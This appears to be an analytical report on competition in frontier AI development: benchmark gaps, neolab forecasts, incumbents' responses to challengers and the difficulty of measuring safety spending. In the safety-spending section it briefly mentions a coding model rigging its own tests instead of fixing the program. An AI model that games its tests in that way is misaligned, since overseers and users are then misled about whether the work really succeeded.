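Google is harder to classify because Epoch's analysis starts in 2023 and doesn't show whether Google led before GPT-4. In May 2023 its best model, PaLM 2, was more than 11 points behind GPT-4, and Google didn't take the record until March 2025. Google was already an established firm, so its success is weak evidence about what start-ups can do. No company has taken the record for the first time since March 2025, and the last start-up to do so was Anthropic in February 2024.

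Anthropic also had an easier target. The record for models without step-by-step reasoning rose by about 6 points a year, while the frontier since September 2024 has risen by 14. Anthropic improved by about 11 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, which was enough to catch GPT-4. An entrant improving at that rate today would fall about three points further behind the frontier each year.

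### Firms that came close

The next table shows how far six other developers' models were from the top score on the day of release. It compares each developer's smallest gap with the gap for its most recent model in Epoch's September data.

| Developer | Closest model | Gap in points | Latest model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 0.6 | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 6.3 |
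| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.2 (August 2026) | 7.3 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | 2.5 | Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 19.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (July 2025) | 2.7 | Qwen 3.8 Max (August 2026) | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | 7.3 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 4.2 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.2 |

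The comparison exaggerates how far these firms have slipped, because the smallest of many gaps is usually smaller than a typical one and Mistral's latest entry is a mid-sized model. Still, none of the six firms' latest releases came within five points of the record.

xAI came closest. Grok 4's 90% interval overlapped with that of o3-pro, the leader at the time, so the two were effectively tied, and xAI has a fair claim to have joined the leading group that month. It was then about two years old. In the seven months before Grok 4, its best score had risen by 16 points, a rate of about 28 points a year. So a young company was still able to catch up after the frontier began moving faster, at least with the largest known training run behind it.

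The tie lasted only a month, until GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by about three points. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with only about an eighth as much compute as xAI used for Grok 4. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, so the ratio could be well off, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly eight for the two models to have used the same amount.

Meta got within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. Nine months later, its Llama 4 Maverick was more than 11 points behind the record. Its first Muse model, released in April 2026, narrowed the gap to six points, but Meta had not narrowed it further by August. Amazon and Nvidia, which supply much of the compute that other developers use, were further behind. Amazon's Nova Pro was about 13 points behind the record when it came out in December 2024, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was almost 19 points behind in June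 2026. Owning chips does not by itself produce a frontier model, though the two companies may not have tried very hard to lead, since both earn money from selling compute to the developers that do.

Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than Mistral, but they have not led either. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. Kimi K3 was near the short end of that range. It scored 157.3 in July 2026, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to pass that level.

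Chinese developers have much less revenue to pay for their next attempt to reach the frontier. The six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

### Open-weight models and cheap models

Most Chinese developers in the table publish the parameters of at least some models, so China's lag overlaps with the lag of open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At the frontier's recent pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the lag looks larger in points than the four-month average suggests. On cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight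 models tune them more heavily to common benchmarks than developers of closed models do, which would inflate the open-weight models' general scores.

In April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5's release, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5 with roughly a seventh of the estimated training compute. This is evidence for Goldstein and Salib's claim that matching an old frontier costs far less than reaching it first, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek could lead.

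The OECD's count of developers on its economic frontier rose from two to eight, but a developer can be on this frontier without leading in capability. The OECD combines common benchmarks into a quality score and compares it with the price per token. Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $40 for a million tokens, model B scores 40 and costs $5, and model C scores 38 and costs $8. A and B are both on the frontier, though only A leads in capability. C isn't on it, because B scores higher and costs less.

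An entrant can therefore reach the OECD's frontier by cutting its price. According to TecAdmin, Alibaba charged $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max in November, while Anthropic charged $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. However, the OECD warns that a low price per token does not guarantee a low bill, because AI agents use far more tokens for each task.

The eight developers include newcomers from the United States and China, and the number of language models on sale rose from 22 to 453 in just over two years. So entrants have done well in cheap models while the same three companies have set every capability record, much as Christensen's theory predicts.

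### What the neolabs have built

Neolabs are trying to enter at the frontier. Counts of them vary with the definition and the period covered. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 founded over two years, with a combined $23 billion. Radical Ventures' higher figures cover three years. Fewer than 35% of the neolabs in The Economist's count had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

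Funding is concentrated in a few companies. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's company, has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. It has about 50 employees, no product and no public model. SSI says its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, meaning a system that exceeds human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks. It also says it will keep safety ahead of capability as it develops this system.

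Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, was among the first of the well-funded neolabs to release a general model. Its 975-billion-parameter model, Inkling, scored 148.7 on the ECI in July 2026. The smaller Inkling-Small scored 150.2, although their intervals overlap. Both scored close to GPT-5, which was then 11 months old. The fifth-highest model in Epoch's September data scored 158.9, about ten points above Inkling.

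The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has changed scale, so its older scores can't be compared directly with newer ones. Inkling scored 41 at its launch and ranked thirteenth, but FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* converts that score to about 25 on the current scale. The table leaves out the old score. FutureSearch does not say which version it used for Beam 1.0, the first model from the neolab Reflection AI, but it compares Beam directly with the fifth-placed model, presumably on the current scale.

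| Model | Date | Score on the Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | About 25, after conversion |
| Beam 1.0 (Reflection AI) | October 2026 | 30 |
| Fifth-placed model | October 2026 | 54 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | November 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 65 |

A lab with a poor first model can still make a good third one, as Anthropic did. Inkling 2 Mini is also a small model, which Thinking Machines probably never meant to lead the field. But these are the only public results from neolabs with billions to spend, and they are far below those of the best models.

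### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast how much compute and capital each of six neolabs would have at the end of 2028, how many senior people each would hire from the three largest laboratories by August 2027, and when each would first have a frontier model. Its article summarises the forecasters' reasons for each lab but gives no formula that others could rerun. The ranges appear to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and "never" means that the forecasters give at least a 10% chance that the lab will never have a frontier model.

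| Neolab | Raised so far | Compute at end of 2028, median and range | First frontier model, median and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | 0.29 GW (0.06–1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027–July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW (0.01–0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028–never) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | More than $2 billion | 0.9 GW (0.15–1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028–June 2041) |
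| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW (0.025–0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029–never) |
| Discovery Loop | First round still open at the time of the forecast | 0.21 GW (0.01–1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029–never) |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | 0.028 GW (0.003–0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030–never) |

The best-equipped lab in the table would have about half as much compute at the end of 2028 as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. FutureSearch does not always expect labs with more compute to reach the frontier sooner. It expects Thinking Machines to have about three times as much compute as SSI but to reach the frontier nine months later, and it expects Reflection to get there before Thinking Machines with less than a seventh as much compute.

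FutureSearch's definition of success may be part of the explanation. A lab that releases models needs one in the top five of a recognised index. A lab that doesn't, such as SSI, can qualify if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that its model is frontier-class. The second test leaves more room for judgement, and SSI has the earliest forecast date. FutureSearch also gives Reflection credit for publishing its models, which makes success easier to see.

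Reaching the top five is easier than opening a new tier, since the lab doesn't have to come first. But it can still be hard, because one company can fill several places. In Epoch's September data, the top five models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's best was tenth, so Google would not have had a frontier model by that test either.

The long medians also hide the chance of an early surprise. By July 2028, SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines would each have at least a 10% chance of having a frontier model. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one had succeeded would be at least

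1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

A slowdown among the leaders would help all three, so their chances are probably linked, and that link would lower the figure. Even so, it is risky to conclude from six distant medians that no neolab will arrive this decade.

The ECI offers a rough check on the 10% forecast for Thinking Machines. Inkling-Small is 8.7 points below the fifth-placed model in the September data. If fifth place rises by 14 points a year, Thinking Machines has to gain about 37 points in two years to catch up, or a little over 18 a year. xAI improved faster than that for seven months, but it had much more compute than Thinking Machines has now. A 10% chance of sustaining that pace for two years seems reasonable, though perhaps a little generous. It may seem more reasonable once Nvidia starts to deliver the gigawatt of systems that Thinking Machines has arranged from early 2027.

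FutureSearch goes beyond its own numbers when it argues that investors who back neolabs must be betting that today's language models will stop improving, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would build superintelligence first. The frontier had shown no such plateau by September 2026. But investors can back a neolab without expecting one, because a 10% chance of an enormous return can justify a billion dollars, and an incumbent may buy the company or hire its staff long before the neolab has a frontier model. FutureSearch's author also expects superhuman AI around 2031, and the neolabs would look less late to someone who expects it in 2045.

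### Whether a new approach can beat scale

Several neolab founders think they can catch the leaders without using the same methods. David Silver, who founded Ineffable Intelligence after a long career at DeepMind, compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants systems to learn from their own experience instead. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI and is working on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Discovery Loop hopes to automate research. If one of them is right, the leaders' large stocks of chips may be much less of an advantage than they seem.

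The history of the ECI supports half of this argument. A new method produced the two largest jumps in the top score, 6.6 points with o1-mini and 6.0 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models. The frontier has since advanced more than twice as fast as before. GPT-5 is further evidence, because it scored higher than Grok 4 with much less training compute, if Epoch's compute estimates are roughly right.

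OpenAI was already a frontier incumbent with a string of records when it introduced reasoning models, and every later record-holder was an incumbent or Google. The only recent change of method therefore came from an incumbent, but one case is too small a sample to show that outsiders can't produce the next.

Thinking Machines has at least tried a different design. Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times instead of using new layers at each step. Artificial Analysis (2026) places it on the Pareto frontier for intelligence against active parameters (those used for each token), meaning that no model in the comparison scores higher without using more of them. This is promising for efficiency, but many ideas that help small models stop helping at scale, and it is unknown whether this design would keep its advantage in a much larger model.

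The ECI is also poor at detecting some of the alternatives. A world model that can't answer written questions won't get a score, however good it is, so AMI Labs could make a lot of progress without appearing on any chart in this field. It still would not lead a tier of general models until its system could do the general work that the index measures.

If a neolab found the next big method, other labs might soon have it too. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and R1 scored higher than the first of them but lower than the full o1.

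## How established developers have responded to challengers

Established developers have responded to challengers by copying their methods, reorganising their own research, hiring or financing the people behind rival models, threatening to cut off a competitor's supply, and supporting safety laws. In most of these cases the challenger was a large company or already close to the frontier, so the cases are better evidence of how incumbents treat a serious threat than of how they treat a neolab without a product.

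### Two code reds

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai redirected many groups and moved staff from other departments onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. Quartz reports that Google gave its AI team 100 days to build a competitor. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that Alphabet also asked the two founders for help.

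In April 2023 Google merged Brain, its in-house research team, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Alba and Love (2023) described this as the latest move to keep Google from falling behind. Pichai wrote on the Google blog that one team with all of the company's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The two groups had been internal rivals, as The Next Web notes, so the merger probably also ended some duplicated work.

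Google took a long time to recover. It released its first Gemini model in December 2023, a year after the code red, and soon had to apologise for inaccurate images and text, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). Its AI-written search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. Google first took the ECI record at the end of March 2025, about 27 months after the code red. Gemini had 650 million monthly users that October and 900 million regular users by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

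OpenAI declared its own code red on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Sam Altman told staff to put more resources into improving ChatGPT and to delay other projects, including advertising. This postponed advertising revenue when OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, Goldman reports, and needed growing revenue to satisfy investors.

Ten days later, GPT-5.2 Pro took back the ECI record. The code red did little to bring this about, because Altman had already promised in his memo that a model due the following week beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. The memo was mainly about the product, where the result is less clear. Gemini kept gaining users over the next six months. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time of the memo, a stricter count than Gemini's monthly one because it leaves out most people who open a chatbot only once a month.

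The two emergencies had the same name but involved very different problems. OpenAI was a few weeks behind on a product it already sold, while Google had to turn research into a product it had never released.

### Google's recovery and Meta's difficulties

Meta began rebuilding its AI group in 2025, after Llama 4 Maverick came out more than 11 ECI points behind the record. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for just under half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, which also recruited researchers from OpenAI.

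The new lab's first model cut that gap to six points in April 2026, although the record had risen by 14 points in the meantime. Meta's best score had therefore risen quickly, by about 19 points in a year, but the gap had not narrowed further by August, and Meta has never held the record.

Google has returned to the front of AI development, while Meta has not. In 2022, the replacement effect gave Google a reason to hesitate because, as Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* pointed out, its own chatbot might reduce its advertising revenue. That reason faded once ChatGPT appeared, and Google already had the researchers, chips and users to respond. It put Gemini 3 into many of its products on the day of release.

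Pichai gave a different explanation in 2025, saying that Google's chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google, though he thought the company would probably have launched it a few months later. This sounds self-serving, but the criticism Google received when its AI search answers recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks suggests that he had a point. His explanation also fits the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which a well-known company has to meet a stricter standard than a newcomer.

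Neither explanation implies that Google was bad at research. The rivalry between Brain and DeepMind suggests some organisational problems of the kind Henderson and Clark described, and the merger may have helped fix them. But outsiders cannot tell how much of Google's recovery came from the merger and how much from greater effort.

The replacement effect is a weaker explanation for Meta. Meta earns its money from advertising on social networks, which chatbots replace less directly than they do search engines, and it gave away the parameters of its Llama models. It was not short of chips either, since Epoch AI's median estimate for Meta's lab in December 2025 was about 84% of its estimate for Anthropic. With similar resources but weaker models, Meta looks more like the unproductive incumbents in Henderson's study. It also counts against any simple version of Teece's theory, because its models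 are weaker even though it has plenty of users, data and chips.

It is too early to call Meta's rebuilding a failure. If it takes as long as Google's recovery did, Meta will set its first record around September 2027. A record by then would suggest that the old organisation was the problem and that Meta could fix it with money. If the gap stays at six or seven points despite comparable spending, the case that Meta's research has a lasting weakness will be much stronger.

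A firm that concentrates on catching up with the present method may drive out the people working on the next one, and the harm may appear only later. Yann LeCun left Meta after 12 years to start AMI Labs. According to reports collected by Verdict, he could not properly pursue world models inside a company focused on language models. If LeCun is right about language models, Meta's rebuilding will have helped to create a challenger.

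### Hiring the people behind a rival

An established developer can also weaken a challenger, or at least learn from it, by recruiting its founders. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, noted three such deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), and Verdict describes several later departures from neolabs. The table also includes the Scale AI deal and Google's agreement with Windsurf, a maker of coding software.

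| Date | Established developer | Start-up | People who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection | Chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, to run Microsoft AI |
| June 2024 | Amazon | Adept | Chief executive David Luan, to run one of Amazon's AI units |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | Chief executive Noam Shazeer, to help lead Gemini |
| June 2025 | Meta | Scale AI | Chief executive Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's new lab |
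| June 2025 | Meta | Safe Superintelligence | Co-founder Daniel Gross |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | Chief executive Varun Mohan and part of his team |
| October 2025 | Meta | Thinking Machines Lab | Co-founder Andrew Tulloch |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab | Co-founder Luke Metz and technology chief Barret Zoph |

These moves had different triggers. Shazeer had left Google and publicly called it too risk-averse, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back. That expense resulted partly from Google's earlier hesitation. Meta hired Gross after trying and failing to buy Safe Superintelligence. Its recruitment of Tulloch reportedly followed another rejected bid, although Verdict presents the connection as a rumour.

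Those refusals show a gap in Salant's argument that an efficient entrant can develop a technology and sell it to the incumbent. The entrant's owners can decline to sell, but its employees can still leave, and employees hold much of an AI laboratory's knowledge. One company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. An incumbent can therefore gain part of a challenger's knowledge by hiring its employees, without the challenger's consent and without paying its investors.

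Developers that recruited from challengers had mixed results. Google took the ECI record about seven months after Shazeer returned, but it had also been working on Gemini since 2023. Amazon's Nova Pro was about 13 points behind the record six months after the Adept deal. Microsoft has never held the record, either before or after hiring staff from Inflection. This pattern would make sense if a few excellent researchers can help a laboratory that already works well but cannot make up for the problems of one that does not.

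The damage to the start-ups is also hard to measure. Thinking Machines lost its technology chief in January 2026 and released its Inkling model six months later. Losing staff to poaching may have delayed the model or made it weaker, but it did not stop the company from releasing it. According to Verdict, the problem is general, because even highly valued start-ups struggle to match what a company such as Meta can pay.

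Staff also leave incumbents for challengers. Murati took about 20 former OpenAI employees with her when she started Thinking Machines. Incumbents train many of their own future challengers, so hiring some of them back may delay entry without reducing the number of people able to attempt it.

### Owning part of the challenger

Cloud companies have taken large stakes in the two most successful start-ups. By early 2025, according to public reports that the FTC's staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft first invested in 2019, well before ChatGPT, more to back a promising laboratory than to respond to a threat. Google first invested in 2023, when it was trying to catch up.

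The investors get some of their money back quickly, because the agreements require the start-ups to spend much of it on the investor's cloud services. Anthropic reportedly agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. As an invented example, suppose that Amazon invests $4 billion, Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud, and each dollar of cloud services costs Amazon 70 cents to provide. Amazon's net outlay is then $2.8 billion, and it keeps its shares in Anthropic.

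The FTC ordered all five companies to hand over internal documents, which gave its staff a rare view of the investors' motives. One cloud company wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, "we risk not participating in developing the necessary IP". Another document described a partnership as a way to see years in advance what infrastructure AI would need. One partner saw weekly revenue figures. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, which amounts to distillation with permission. The published report does not identify which company wrote what, so it cannot be used to compare the conduct of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

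This arrangement can hold a challenger back. Some agreements restricted the start-up's use of other clouds, and changing supplier is slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI was apparently still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership. Other entrants may suffer more. One cloud company admitted in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power but could not sign long contracts. Chips were scarce, and a few large customers had taken most of them at steep discounts.

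In the FTC press release, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, warned that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of inputs. Andrew Ferguson, then a fellow commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible harms. He argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that a quick study of three partnerships cannot support conclusions about a whole industry. He was right about that, since FTC staff wrote in the report that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond its scope.

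Ferguson nevertheless shared the worry and wanted the agency to ensure that large technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". Whether or not they tried, the investors have not gained such control so far. OpenAI and Anthropic now each rent computing power from several suppliers, and both have led the ECI for longer than Google has. Microsoft and Amazon have profited from frontier AI without developing frontier models themselves, which is close to what Teece's theory predicts.

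A neolab has less bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic do now, so it might have to accept the exclusive terms that they no longer have to.

### OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor

In June 2026 SpaceX decided to buy Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion. It wanted a coding product that could compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceXAI was already training a model with Cursor. But Cursor also sold access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would soon be supplying a direct rival.

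SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership, which helps to explain why it acted quickly.

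IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) instead argues that OpenAI was using access to its models as a competitive weapon, to the benefit of its own coding tool, Codex. Both readings may be right, since a company can distrust a customer and also be glad to see it weakened.

Whether an established developer gains by withdrawing its models from a rival's product depends on the other suppliers. Suppose OpenAI earns three times as much from each developer who uses Codex as from each who uses its models through Cursor. If it withdraws from Cursor, it gains only if more than a third of the developers who used its models there switch to Codex, assuming the rest stop using its models. That might happen if OpenAI were the only good supplier. But The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reports that within hours Anthropic said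 it would add compute to support Claude in Cursor. With Claude still available there, developers had less reason to leave.

OpenAI never carried out its threat to cut off Cursor's access to its models. On 12 November it extended that access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The companies have not disclosed the price, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but the agreement includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs.

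The protections support OpenAI's stated reason, since it seems to have got some of the assurances it wanted. Without the details, though, outsiders can't tell how much protection they give. *OpenAI fait volte-face*, from the French site Clubic, relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it does to Anthropic. Nobody has confirmed either.

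There is no public sign that OpenAI gained anything from the dispute. Its models were never removed from Cursor's standard service, and even after a cutoff, developers could have kept using them in Cursor with their own accounts. However, SpaceX could bargain with a $60 billion product and a large fleet of chips. A neolab that depends on an incumbent's coding agents for its research has neither, so it would find it much harder to get a similar decision reversed.

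### Supporting safety laws

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, shortly before the governor signed it. But OpenAI and Meta both opposed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government.

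Critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Safety rules often have a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over more revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could cover it with about five hours of sales at its rate in the first half of 2026, while Discovery Loop would have to take it from its first funding round. Ferguson quotes his own earlier warning that a hasty regulatory response would "further entrench Big Tech incumbents". The charge of capture goes further than this warning, because it claims that incumbents support the rules in order to entrench themselves. Supporting that claim requires evidence about their motives.

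The argument about compliance costs is persuasive for small companies that build on existing models, but weaker for an entrant trying to open a new tier. Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure would use up $20 million in less than five hours. A neolab with enough money for a frontier training programme could also afford the paperwork. Licensing would be a greater danger to it, because an official could refuse the licence or take a year to grant it, and incumbents might influence the criteria.

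Supporters of common rules reply that a company may want a law because it would lose money by being careful alone. Suppose extra testing would save each of two rival developers 2 in liability and lost trust, but the delay would cost each of them 1. A developer that tests alone also loses 4 in sales to its rival, which leaves it 3 worse off. If a law makes both test, neither loses sales to the other, and each is 1 better off. Both therefore have a selfish reason to support the law, even though neither would have tested voluntarily. Gan's model has the same structure.

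Both arguments predict that incumbents will support safety laws, so their support is poor evidence for either. The specific provisions they ask for are better evidence. A company that wants protection from newcomers should prefer licences, expensive procedures and no exemptions for small firms, while one that mainly wants to be free to take precautions should care most about whether the law binds its closest competitors, and should accept exemptions for firms that do not threaten it.

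SB 53 fits the second description better. It covers developers whose training runs use more than 10^26 operations, a fifth of the estimated total for Grok 4, and applies its heaviest duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Most neolabs fall below at least one of these thresholds. Anthropic's endorsement of the law is therefore weak evidence of regulatory capture, though Altman's licensing proposal is easier to reconcile with that charge.

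Under the revenue limit, however, a neolab with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a model that rivals the leaders' without facing the same duties. The leaders would then again be in the position of a developer that tests alone. A limit based only on compute would cover that neolab once it trained at that scale, but it would also impose the full set of duties before the company had any income to pay for them.

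## What developers spend on safety

Anthropic had to disclose its finances to sell shares, but the disclosures do not include a safety budget. Tom's Hardware lists the company's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. All three include compute, which Anthropic manages as one shared pool. The company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

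Better accounts would not settle how much developers spend on safety, because a lot of research makes a product both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which then made ChatGPT much more pleasant to use. Similarly, stopping a coding model from rigging its own tests instead of fixing the program is safety work, but customers will also pay for the result.

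Suppose a developer devotes 4% of its research compute to work that only improves safety, 20% to work that improves both safety and capability, and 76% to work that only improves capability. It can honestly report a safety share of 4% or 24%, depending on whether it counts the work that improves both. Two developers doing identical research could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of six.

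Caution can also cost developers revenue, which does not appear as spending. When a critic questioned Anthropic's record, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed measures including delaying its Mythos model, filtering requests about biology very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or an average of $5.6 billion a month, so losing 5% of sales during a one-month delay would cost it $280 million.

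### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the best available figure for any leading developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measures of progress inside AI companies, one of which is how a company divides its compute.

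Press accounts disagree about a second number, 12%. EconoTimes gives it as the share for research driven by AI, while Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that between 6% and 12% went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Both accounts include the 6% figure, so it is safer to use.

If two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of nearly $10 billion still went to training, research and internal use, and 6% of that went to safety, safety work cost roughly $400 million in the quarter, or $1.6 billion a year. That is more than Discovery Loop's entire first funding round, but only about 4% of Anthropic's compute bill.

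The estimate is rough, since internal use includes work that is not research, and one week in July may have been unusual. The share can also change when spending on safety does not. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute and a new training run adds another 50, the share falls from 6% to 4%. The figure covers only research compute, so it would leave out salaries and probably the filters that check customers' requests while the company serves them.

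Even an exact figure for safety spending would not show what the developer gave up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive, while moving them from capability research delays those capabilities and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A developer could therefore double its safety share without delaying new capabilities, by taking the chips from customers.

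The spending may still be useful. In Gan's baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety work early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within a percentage point of the result under the best rule he tested that also slows capability research. The 75% is an assumption, as in his earlier model. He also finds that fixing a safety share in advance has little downside unless the safety work advances capability. The overlap between safety and capability research is then more than an accounting problem, because a promise to spend more on safety can also bring forward the systems that need to be made safe.

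### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The 20% applied to a fixed stock of compute, so it became a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity as the company grew. A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 was about 2% of what it had two years later. "Secured" may also have covered capacity on order, which would make the promise larger. Fortune later reported that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over the four years.

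Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the work into other research groups.

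Fortune's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company after a dispute may not describe it fairly. But Leike complained about the same thing under his own name, and OpenAI published no figures at the time to answer him. The reports are good evidence that the team got much less than OpenAI had promised, though they don't establish how much it got.

OpenAI made the promise when GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival, and Anthropic caught up about eight months later. That timing is consistent with the theory that a leader drops safety work when a challenger gets close. It is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that chips were scarce throughout and a team with no product to sell had the lowest priority for them.

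### Staff, testing and outside access

Counting staff avoids some of the problems with measuring compute, but companies seldom publish the number. One of the few figures for OpenAI came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. The count also depends on how a company organises its teams. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, a count of safety-team staff would have missed any researcher who moved to another group and continued the same work.

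Job advertisements are easier to collect but harder to interpret. An advertisement shows that a company wants to hire, not that it has hired, and one advertisement can cover several posts. Researchers also have to decide whether "safeguards", "security" and "policy" jobs all count as safety. Counts of advertisements also miss hires at small laboratories that recruit through friends.

The length of testing is also an unreliable measure. Two developers may each test a model for four weeks, one with a few people typing questions and the other with thousands of automated agents running day and night. Test results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. Weak elicitation saves money and makes the model look safer. Developers describe their tests in *system cards*, documents they publish with new models, but the tests in a long card may be shallow,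 and a developer that releases no models has no occasion to write one.

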